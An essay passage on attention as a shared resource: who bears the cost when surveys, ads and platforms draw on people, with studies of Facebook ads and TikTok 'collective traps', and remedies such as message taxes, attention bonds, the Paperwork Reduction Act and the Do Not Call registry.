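Hardin's herdsmen ruin themselves by overgrazing their shared pasture, but in George's account the betting app makes money and the gambler bears the loss. Unlike grass, people can also refuse or leave, so a decline in goodwill may be bad for some people and good for others.

The costs can fall on four groups.

| Who bears the cost | Surveys | Reports to volunteer software projects |
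|---|---|---|
| Those who draw on people | Other pollsters get more refusals | Other reporters wait longer |
| The people they draw on | Respondents lose time and patience | Maintainers work evenings and weekends |
| Other people | A clinic's calls go unanswered | Maintainers' families see less of them |
| Later users | Readers get less precise job figures | People run software with unfixed flaws |

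### When those who take also lose

Dasgupta (1989), in *The Environment as a Commodity*, argues that harm in a commons is by definition reciprocal, as it is among Hardin's herdsmen. By contrast, a timber company that clears a hillside makes floods worse for farmers in the valley, who do the company no harm.

The same distinction applies to companies that contact the public. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to send one more message to the same people. In both cases below, each company gains $5 from its own message, whatever the others do.

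| | Senders mostly harm each other | Senders mostly harm recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one message to each other sender | $1 | $0.20 |
| Cost of one message to recipients | $2 | $8 |
| Result for each sender if all ten send | −$4 | +$3.20 |
| Result for recipients if all ten send | −$20 | −$80 |

Sending all ten messages does more harm than good in both cases. Only the left-hand column shows a tragedy of the commons, because there the companies themselves would welcome a rule that stopped everyone. In the right-hand column, the companies profit while the recipients bear the harm, which economists would call an ordinary externality. If the messages also deceive people, the companies wrong them as well.

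If Leeper's account of surveys is correct, pollsters harm one another by lowering response rates for everyone who runs surveys. Poor advertisements on Google similarly harm other advertisers by making people ignore better ads. A recommender that shifts someone's taste to suit its own catalogue harms that person rather than other recommenders, unless rivals push the person's taste in such conflicting directions that they all lose.

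Dasgupta explains that when users of a commons are in similar positions, a joint limit helps them all about equally, so policymakers don't have to choose between fairness and efficiency. When the harm runs one way, the outcome depends on who holds the rights. If the timber company has a right to log, the farmers must pay it to stop, and thousands of poor farmers are unlikely to organise well enough to do that.

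Pandora's subscribers were in a slightly similar position, since they paid the company to stop interrupting them. But they were also paying for music, whereas the farmers get nothing from the timber company.

### What advertisements cost Facebook's users

The nine-year Facebook experiment measured the harm to the people whose attention a company sells. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned some new users to see almost no advertisements. In March and April 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 13,449 of these users and 39,717 ordinary ones in 13 countries. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month. They later honoured some participants' choices, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

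The median user who saw advertisements wanted $31.04, compared with $31.95 for the median user who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% range from $3.06 less to $1.25 more for those who saw advertisements. The advertisements may have done the typical user no harm, perhaps because useful ones made up for irritating ones.

Yet people who saw advertisements had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. The researchers suggest that advertisements may have drawn these users to other websites. Facebook therefore got less of its users' time, with no detectable loss to the users. A smaller fish stock is bad for whoever depends on it, but the time Facebook lost still belonged to its users.

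Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study. The team compared almost no advertising with the normal amount, so the result doesn't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its advertising. They also didn't vary how much personal data Facebook used to choose the ads. In slides about the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a full account would include what people bought after clicking, as well as the effects on advertisers and Facebook.

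A median can also hide serious harm to a few people. If advertisements tempt one user in a hundred to gamble away their savings, the median will barely change. Some estimates for smaller groups are too imprecise to show whether advertisements raised or lowered the median. In the United States, the median was $4.38 lower for people who saw advertisements, but the 95% range ran from $12.82 lower to $4.07 higher.

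### A platform that many users would pay to close

The amount someone would need to be paid to leave Facebook doesn't measure how much they benefit from its existence, because leaving while their friends stay means missing news and invitations. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that separated the two values. The researchers asked how much users would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions.

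| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the researchers also ask other students to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

On average, the same people who wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit together. They were therefore $24 worse off using TikTok along with everyone else than if nobody on campus used it, and a further $55 worse off if they alone quit. In total, being the only one left out was $79 worse than nobody using TikTok. The equivalent total for Instagram is $53.

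Students who had never joined were also worse off. Among those who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay something for the others to stop using it. An earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that students without a TikTok account would pay $67 on average and those without an Instagram account would pay $39, though the second figure comes from only 25 people.

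The students are in much the same position as Hardin's herdsmen. Each one who joins makes it a little harder for the rest to stay away, and many end up worse off than if nobody had joined. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best choice leaves them all worse off. But the students don't deplete a stock, and the company that collects their attention profits from the pressure to join.

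A company can even attract users by making it worse to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X doesn't show them full threads. Similarly, Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, describes research from UNSW Business School on how platforms can keep people simply by making it worse to leave than to stay.

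Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so they weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology. But the sample was narrow. According to the 2023 version, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Some refused over privacy concerns, and others because they didn't want to be without the app while their friends still had it. The main results came from 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users.

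The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Instagram participants thought there was about a 45% chance of this. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so the study probably underestimated the trap because of participants' doubt. There was also disagreement behind the averages. About 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users would not pay to have everyone leave, and many of them would lose something they valued if the platform closed.

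The Facebook experiment can't detect a trap of this kind. Participants said how much money they would need to leave Facebook while everyone else stayed, and someone who wished Facebook had never existed might still want $31 to do that. The experiment remains a fair test of the direct effect of advertisements, because both groups would lose the same contact with friends if they left.

### When refusing protects people

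Depletion can be good for the people who are the resource. Suppose someone gets 20 calls a month from unknown numbers and would pay 50 cents to avoid the bother of answering each one. One of the calls, from an honest caller, is worth $4 to them. Answering all 20 leaves this person $6 worse off, so they stop. Their willingness to answer has fallen to zero, which is bad for every caller, including the honest one, but good for the person being called. People who stop believing an unreliable source protect themselves in the same way.

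Companies can lose a lot when people refuse to let apps collect their data. ITIF's *Privacy, Selfishness, and the Internet Commons* (2021), a commentary from an American technology think tank, gives the example of a small tea seller that used to spend $27 on advertising for each new customer. After many people refused, it paid up to ten times as much.

ITIF concludes that people who opt out of sharing data are selfish. It sees free online services as the commons, which people deplete by using them without contributing data. It argues that if everyone opted out, companies would have to charge or offer worse services, which would be hardest on people with less money.

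This argument has some merit, since a person who blocks all tracking still uses services that other people's data help to fund. But ITIF offers no figures for the harm to poorer users, and the tea seller's old costs left out any value that people placed on their privacy. Dasgupta similarly argues that when the price of timber leaves out flood damage, poor farmers in effect subsidise the buyers, and nobody notices because the subsidy appears in no budget. If people can refuse tracking, the company that caused the harm bears some of it.

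The Facebook result suggests that typical users lose little from normal advertising, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because ITIF is defending the use of personal data to target advertisements and the experiment didn't vary that.

### People who withdraw may count for less

Refusing can also harm the people who refuse. Suppose a city surveys two districts with 1,000 households each to decide where to spend money on childcare.

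| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Households that need childcare | 300 | 100 |
| Response rate | 20% | 60% |
| Households that report a need | 60 | 60 |

A planner who simply counted the answers would divide the money equally, although District A has three times the need. The city could correct this by giving more weight to each answer from District A. That works only if the households that respond are similar to their neighbours who don't. If the poorest families are the most afraid of official letters, the corrected figure will still be too low.

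One household's refusal hardly affects the total. Refusing saves that household some time, while the whole district shares any loss of funding. The residents therefore face a small commons problem of their own, even if the city's other surveys are unaffected. People who refuse because they distrust the government may then get worse services from it, which gives them another reason to distrust it.

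Something similar could happen with human feedback for AI. If people who dislike an assistant stop using it, or never rate its answers, its developer will learn mostly from people who like it. Later versions may then suit the people who disliked it even less. The developer might see higher ratings and conclude that the assistant has improved for everyone.

### Harm that no single company causes

The best reason to speak of a commons is that it draws attention to harm that is invisible in any single request. If 200 organisations each ask someone for three minutes a year, that person loses ten hours. Each can truthfully say its own request made almost no difference, and a complaint against any one of them would seem petty.

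Hardin argued that whether an act is moral depends on the state of the system at the time. His example was a plainsman who killed a bison, ate only the tongue and left the rest. This wasted nothing important when there were millions of bison, but it would be appalling with only a few thousand left. By the same reasoning, a customer survey that was harmless in 1970 may not be harmless now, even with identical questions.

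Small harms can also escape measurement. The Facebook study could not reliably detect a loss of $1 per user per month, which would come to $12 billion a year across a billion users. That loss may not exist, but failing to find harm to a typical person is weak evidence that the total harm is small.

A complaint about one company's conduct can't deal with this harm, because the total number of requests people receive can be too high even if no company behaves badly. Someone has to add up the requests from all companies, and hardly anyone does now.

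### People as a stock to manage

The strongest objection to commons language is that it treats people as a stock to manage for the benefit of those who use them. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the philosopher Martin Heidegger warned that modern technology leads us to see everything as "standing-reserve", a supply kept ready for use. He noted that people already spoke of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. Plunkett (2024) explains that Heidegger thought this outlook prevents us from seeing nature as anything but resources.

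Applying the fishery model to people could harm them. A manager who wanted the largest sustainable harvest of answers would ask how many requests the public could tolerate, but not whether people wanted any of them. The manager would count every refusal as a loss, so they might make it harder to unsubscribe or shame people into taking part, and then treat the increased participation as a recovery of the stock.

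Using people isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that customers use waiters to get food, and waiters use customers to get tips. Immanuel Kant objected to using people merely as a means. In his best-known example, someone borrows money with a false promise to repay it, so the lender can't agree to what is really happening. A pollster who promises a five-minute survey that takes twenty does something similar. This wrongs the respondents even if they don't mind and will happily answer the next survey.

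Consent is harder to judge when people don't know that someone is using them. The Encyclopedia describes lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because he knows the way. He has no chance to agree, yet many people would see nothing wrong with it. A company that learns from the messages users already write might say it is doing the same. One reply is that the stranger has no right to decide who walks behind him, but the company acts wrongly if users have a right to decide how their messages are used. The answer then depends on what rights people have over their data. The Encyclopedia also leaves open whether using information about someone's social media activity counts as using the person at all.

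Hardin's own essay shows both the value and the danger of commons language. He used that language to deny that families have a right to decide how many children to have, which turned the users of the commons into the thing to be controlled. But he also said that he recommended only coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected. By that standard, pollsters can't decide among themselves how often to call the public, because the people who answer the phone are affected too.

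## Which remedies fit: limits, prices, coordination and consent

A limit on how often pollsters may call would help if too many calls have worn people out, but not if people have stopped answering because most calls are scams. Suppose someone gets 100 messages a week and only 20 are worth reading. A rule that halves every sender's messages leaves 10 good ones out of 50, the same share as before. A filter that catches 80% of the junk leaves 20 good ones out of 36, which gives the person much more reason to check the inbox.

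| What has gone wrong | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse: each request leaves less willingness for the next | Fewer requests in total, through a limit or a charge | Better-written requests alone |
| Congestion: too many requests arrive at once | Scheduling, or a price on waiting time, as with AI agents' questions | A long rest |
| Pollution: bad requests put people off good ones | Screening, and penalties for bad senders | An equal limit on everyone |
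| Disuse: people get too little practice | More practice | Fewer requests |
| Unwelcome influence on preferences | Disclosure, consent and a way to undo the change | A quota |

### Charging for messages

Suppose ten companies write to the same customers. One more message would earn its sender $5, but it would also make customers less responsive, which would cost each of the ten companies $1. The sender would gain $4, while the ten companies together would lose $5. Charging the sender $9, the harm to the other nine companies, would turn its $4 gain into a $5 loss, giving it the same reason as the group not to send the message.

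A charge of $5 would also stop this message but would let through a message that earns $8, which leaves the group $2 worse off. A charge of $15 would block a message that earns $12, which the group would want sent. If reading a message also costs customers $2, the right charge rises to $11. Setting the charge correctly therefore requires a fairly good estimate of the harm.

Belgroun and colleagues propose a Pigouvian tax that would make platforms pay for the attention they capture. Ideally, it would equal the difference between what one more unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform. They admit that this is hard to calculate, because someone would have to put a price on people's time and mental health, then subtract benefits such as access to information. Estimates could vary widely. The Facebook experiment put the harm that advertisements do to the median user at anywhere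 from below zero to about $3 a month, without counting wider harms such as political polarisation.

A cruder tax could avoid some of these problems. Belgroun and colleagues describe a proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez to tax platforms on the revenue they earn from each user's time beyond a fixed threshold. They suggest adding a similar charge for notifications. But separate thresholds don't account for the harm that many companies cause together. If the tax starts at 50 notifications a week, ten apps that each send 45 pay nothing, though someone who uses all ten gets 450. A company could also split one app into several to stay below the threshold.

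No country appears to have introduced such a tax. Uganda began taxing social media in 2018, but it charged users instead of companies and aimed more at silencing critics than at protecting attention. A closer precedent is the noise tax that airlines pay at some French airports, which funds measures against noise.

In a 2003 experiment by Kraut and others on charging postage for email, senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

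### Deposits that recipients can keep

A tax on messages falls equally on welcome and unwelcome ones. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a deposit instead, which they call an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, and a stranger must post it before their message is delivered. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it.

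If the deposit is $1, and a recipient keeps it from 90% of advertisers but only 5% of old friends, an advertiser should expect to pay 90 cents on average and a friend 5 cents. Known contacts pay nothing. The deposit leaves the sorting to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

A deposit can do better than a perfect spam filter. If a message is worth $3 to its sender and takes 50 cents' worth of the recipient's time, a filter that considers only the recipient will block it. If the sender instead posts a $1 deposit and the recipient keeps it, both are better off.

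The recipient may also demand too large a deposit. In this example, potential messages are worth from 0 to 10 cents to their senders, with every value equally likely. Sending is free, and reading a message costs the recipient on average 2 cents more than the message is worth to them. The table applies Loder and colleagues' model to a recipient who keeps every deposit, and gives the average result in cents per potential message.

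| Deposit | Senders' gain | Recipient's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 cents (best in total) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 6 cents (best for the recipient) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The recipient who asks for 6 cents does well, but the total benefit is lower than with no deposit because so many worthwhile messages go unsent. Loder and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a government tax could do better in that respect.

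A deposit also deals with only part of a commons problem, because it suits harm to recipients better than harm between senders. In the example with ten companies, a deposit that covered the customers' $2 would still leave the sender with a $2 profit, since nobody would have paid the other nine companies for their losses.

No large email service appears to use sender deposits. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* argues that the system would cost billions of dollars and that people would hate it because it would be a constant source of fraud. For instance, a fraudster could pose as an eager customer to attract messages and then keep the deposits.

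### Official limits on surveys

For decades, the US government has tried to control the burden of its own questions. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, a federal agency generally needs approval before asking ten or more people the same questions within a year. *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, an official handbook, says this applies even when answering is voluntary.

Mechanick (2025), in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, sets out the usual procedure:

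1. The agency publishes its plan and takes public comments for 60 days.
2. It sends the plan, with any changes, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, and takes comments for at least another 30 days.
3. OMB approves or rejects the plan within 60 days of receiving it.
4. Approval lasts no more than three years, after which the agency has to start again.

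The public has some protection against agencies that skip these steps. The government may not penalise anyone for ignoring a request covered by the Act if the request lacks a valid OMB control number (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

Mechanick finds that OMB's reviews of agencies' requests to collect information can remove an enormous amount of unnecessary work, but are useful for only a small fraction of requests. Public comments rarely help. The process usually takes six to nine months, and some agencies give up on collecting information that would have improved their policies. Mechanick would let OMB skip some reviews and concentrate on the requests that matter most.

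The Act also sets no fixed limit on the total. According to GAO, agencies submitted 8,613 requests that were approved between April 2022 and April 2024, about 12 a day. OMB (2023) estimated that the public spent 11.4 billion hours on federal information requests in fiscal year 2018. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) gives a similar figure for this year. Paying taxes and fees accounts for more than half of federal paperwork time, so these totals are weak evidence about surveys, but they do show that reviewing requests one at a time hasn't made the overall burden small.

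Statistics Sweden goes further by coordinating which businesses its surveys approach. It gives each business a permanent random number between 0 and 1, and each survey samples the businesses whose numbers fall within a set range. If one survey uses the range 0 to 0.1 and another uses 0.5 to 0.6, no business gets both. With independent samples of the same size, 1% of businesses would get both.

This spreads the burden without reducing it, and it would do less for households, because few are surveyed twice. Even if two surveys the size of the American Community Survey chose their households independently, fewer than one household in a thousand would get both in a year. Using existing government records to shorten the questionnaire, as Brookings recommends, would help everyone who receives it.

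Central control can also save work for the people who run surveys. Until 2024, the US Office of Personnel Management ran a single survey of federal employees, and the 2024 survey collected 674,000 responses across 86 agencies. In July 2026 the office told agencies to run their own. Federal News Network's *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (2026), a commentary critical of the decision, estimates that each agency will need 24 weeks and predicts that the agencies' results won't be comparable. The office's director had called the central survey costly and of little use to managers.

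### Can survey organisations govern themselves?

Users of a commons sometimes manage it well without a government or an owner. Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations, and in 1990 she identified eight principles that their users tended to follow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists them. The table applies them to household surveys, where the users are survey organisations and the resource is people's willingness to answer.

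| Ostrom's principle | Household surveys |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fails: anyone with a list of phone numbers can start asking |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link what users take to what they contribute | Possible: organisations that send more reminders could pay respondents more |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Difficult: respondents are too numerous to meet, though a sample of them could |
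| Monitors who answer to the users | Fails: nobody sees every request a household gets |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | Fails for callers whom nobody can identify |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Difficult: a pollster can't tell whose earlier call caused a refusal |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | Mostly holds |
| Larger systems have several layers of management | Possible: each university or agency could begin with its own surveys |

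Anonymity makes monitoring and punishment fail. A village can fine a fisherman everyone knows, but a caller can fake a phone number or rent a new one. Even honest organisations find it harder to cooperate when there are many of them, because each one's restraint barely affects the total. Newcomers can then use up whatever the others have saved. arXiv's limit of two papers a month has the same weakness.

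India's rules for commercial calls and texts show that penalties can increase with repeated violations when phone companies can identify the line. Between July and September 2026, the companies barred 110,325 phone lines and similar connections for 15 days after a first violation and cut off 13,777 for a year after repeated violations, according to Business Today's *15.29 lakh spam complaints in 3 months*. The figures don't show whether the penalties reduced spam.

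Paid panels fit Ostrom's principles much better than household surveys do. A panel company knows its customers and participants, keeps a record of every study and can suspend a laboratory that breaks the rules. To follow the third principle as well, it would have to give participants some say over those rules.

### Do Not Call

People can also refuse requests in advance. By the end of September 2025, Americans had placed 258.5 million phone numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Telemarketers must remove these numbers from their lists, and an illegal call can bring a fine of more than $50,000.

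The registry does not block calls, however, so it stops only callers who obey the law. Complaints fell from 5.0 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in 2025. Since 2003, FTC lawsuits have brought in nearly $400 million, or about $18 million a year. ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026) puts scam and unwanted calls at about 2.1 billion a month. At that rate, $18 million a year is less than a tenth of a cent per call. The comparison is rough, since some unwanted calls are legal and other agencies also bring cases, but a scammer has little reason to worry about the fine.

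Phone companies are better placed to stop callers who ignore the list. ConsumerAffairs reports that only 42% of phone companies have fully installed the technology required to verify callers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission voted in November 2026 to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to US phone numbers.

Surveys, charities and political campaigns are exempt, so the registry does not directly limit the overuse Leeper described. It might help pollsters indirectly if people who get fewer sales calls answer the phone more often. It also means that an unexpected sales call to a registered number may be a scam, as WKNO's *Do Not Call Registry* (2026) points out. But the exemption gives dishonest callers a reason to pretend they are conducting a survey.

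When some people refuse sales calls, others can end up getting more of them. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2015) compared American phone markets after the Do Not Call registry took effect in October 2003. Where the number of early registrations was 1% higher, later registrations were 3.1% higher. The likely reason, according to one researcher's university (HKUST, 2017), is that the people least interested in sales calls registered first, so telemarketers found it profitable to call the remaining people more often, and some of them then registered too. The evidence for the extra calls is indirect. A similar shift happens in fisheries when managers close one area and boats crowd into the rest.

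### Handing control to one owner

If one owner ran all ten companies in the earlier example, that owner would hold back the extra message without a tax or an agreement. Google followed this reasoning when it cut its mobile search advertising.

The owner has much less reason to prevent harm to recipients. Suppose a different message earns $5, costs the senders $2 in lost response and costs recipients $8. The owner gains $3 by sending it, although everyone together loses $5. Recipients can change the owner's mind only by leaving or using the service less, and leaving can have its own drawbacks, as it did for the students on TikTok.

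Owners can also profit from selling access. When Yahoo and AOL planned to charge companies that send bulk email for direct access to people's inboxes, Marshall Van Alstyne, a co-inventor of the attention bond, expected less fraud but more advertising from companies that could afford to pay. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, he preferred that senders pay recipients. Both schemes put a price on attention, but under Yahoo and AOL's plan, the email company sets the price and keeps the money.

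Ownership therefore needs outside limits if it is to protect people as well as the resource. The European Union requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Regulators could also give users the right to switch off notifications or recommendations without losing contact with their friends, so that unhappy users have an option short of leaving.

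### Rules for influencing preferences

No one can calculate a sustainable quota of influence on people's preferences, because the formula for the largest sustainable catch, rK/4, requires a natural stock and a growth rate, and preferences have neither. In the earlier film example, the recommender moved a person's taste by 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the result was compared with. A legal limit of 0.25 would allow that influence under the first comparison and forbid it under the other two.

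A regulator could still set a limit, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, but the limit would be a judgement about how much influence is acceptable, not an estimate of how much tastes can withstand. The amount of change is also a poor guide to its value, since a good music teacher and a betting app might change someone's desires equally.

Rules about how the influence happens avoid some of this difficulty. The government could ban endless scrolling, require companies to explain its effects, or require them to leave it off until the user turns it on. Belgroun and colleagues prefer incentives and adjustable features to bans, at least for adults.

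Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to require, and it lets people discount a message when they know who paid for it. Belgroun and colleagues propose grading AI apps from A to E, with lower grades for features such as autoplay and emotional manipulation. Companies might then redesign their apps to earn a better grade. But cigarette warnings have had a limited effect on smoking, and someone may know why an app is hard to put down and still be unable to stop using it.

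Consent gives people more control if companies ask before the influence begins, as Alice's case showed. The default also matters, because only 16.64% of India's phone subscribers have registered a preference about commercial messages. More than 1.1 billion haven't. Some of them may welcome the messages, while others may not know they have a choice. If companies had to ask first, people who did nothing wouldn't receive the messages.

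It is hard to guarantee that users can reverse a change in their preferences. A user can switch off autoplay or delete their viewing history, but this resets only the software. Someone who has come to like fast, loud films will still choose them, and a new recommender will soon learn to offer them. The company could keep a record of the person's earlier choices and let them compare those with their current ones, although this would require storing more personal data.

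An off switch is most useful against habits, if people can bring themselves to use it. Prior consent matters most for systems that could cause a lasting change in users' tastes, such as an AI companion designed to form a relationship with its user.

Individual consent can't protect variety or independence, because each person's choice also affects everyone who relies on the public's judgement. Fishery managers sometimes close an area to all fishing, partly to see what the sea is like without it. A company could keep a random group of willing users on a version without personalised recommendations, much as Facebook has kept some users almost free of advertisements. Comparing that group with other users would show how much the recommendations had changed them, and the group could also supply more independent ratings of the company's products. Its members would still use other companies' systems,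 so several companies might have to exempt the same people from personalised recommendations.
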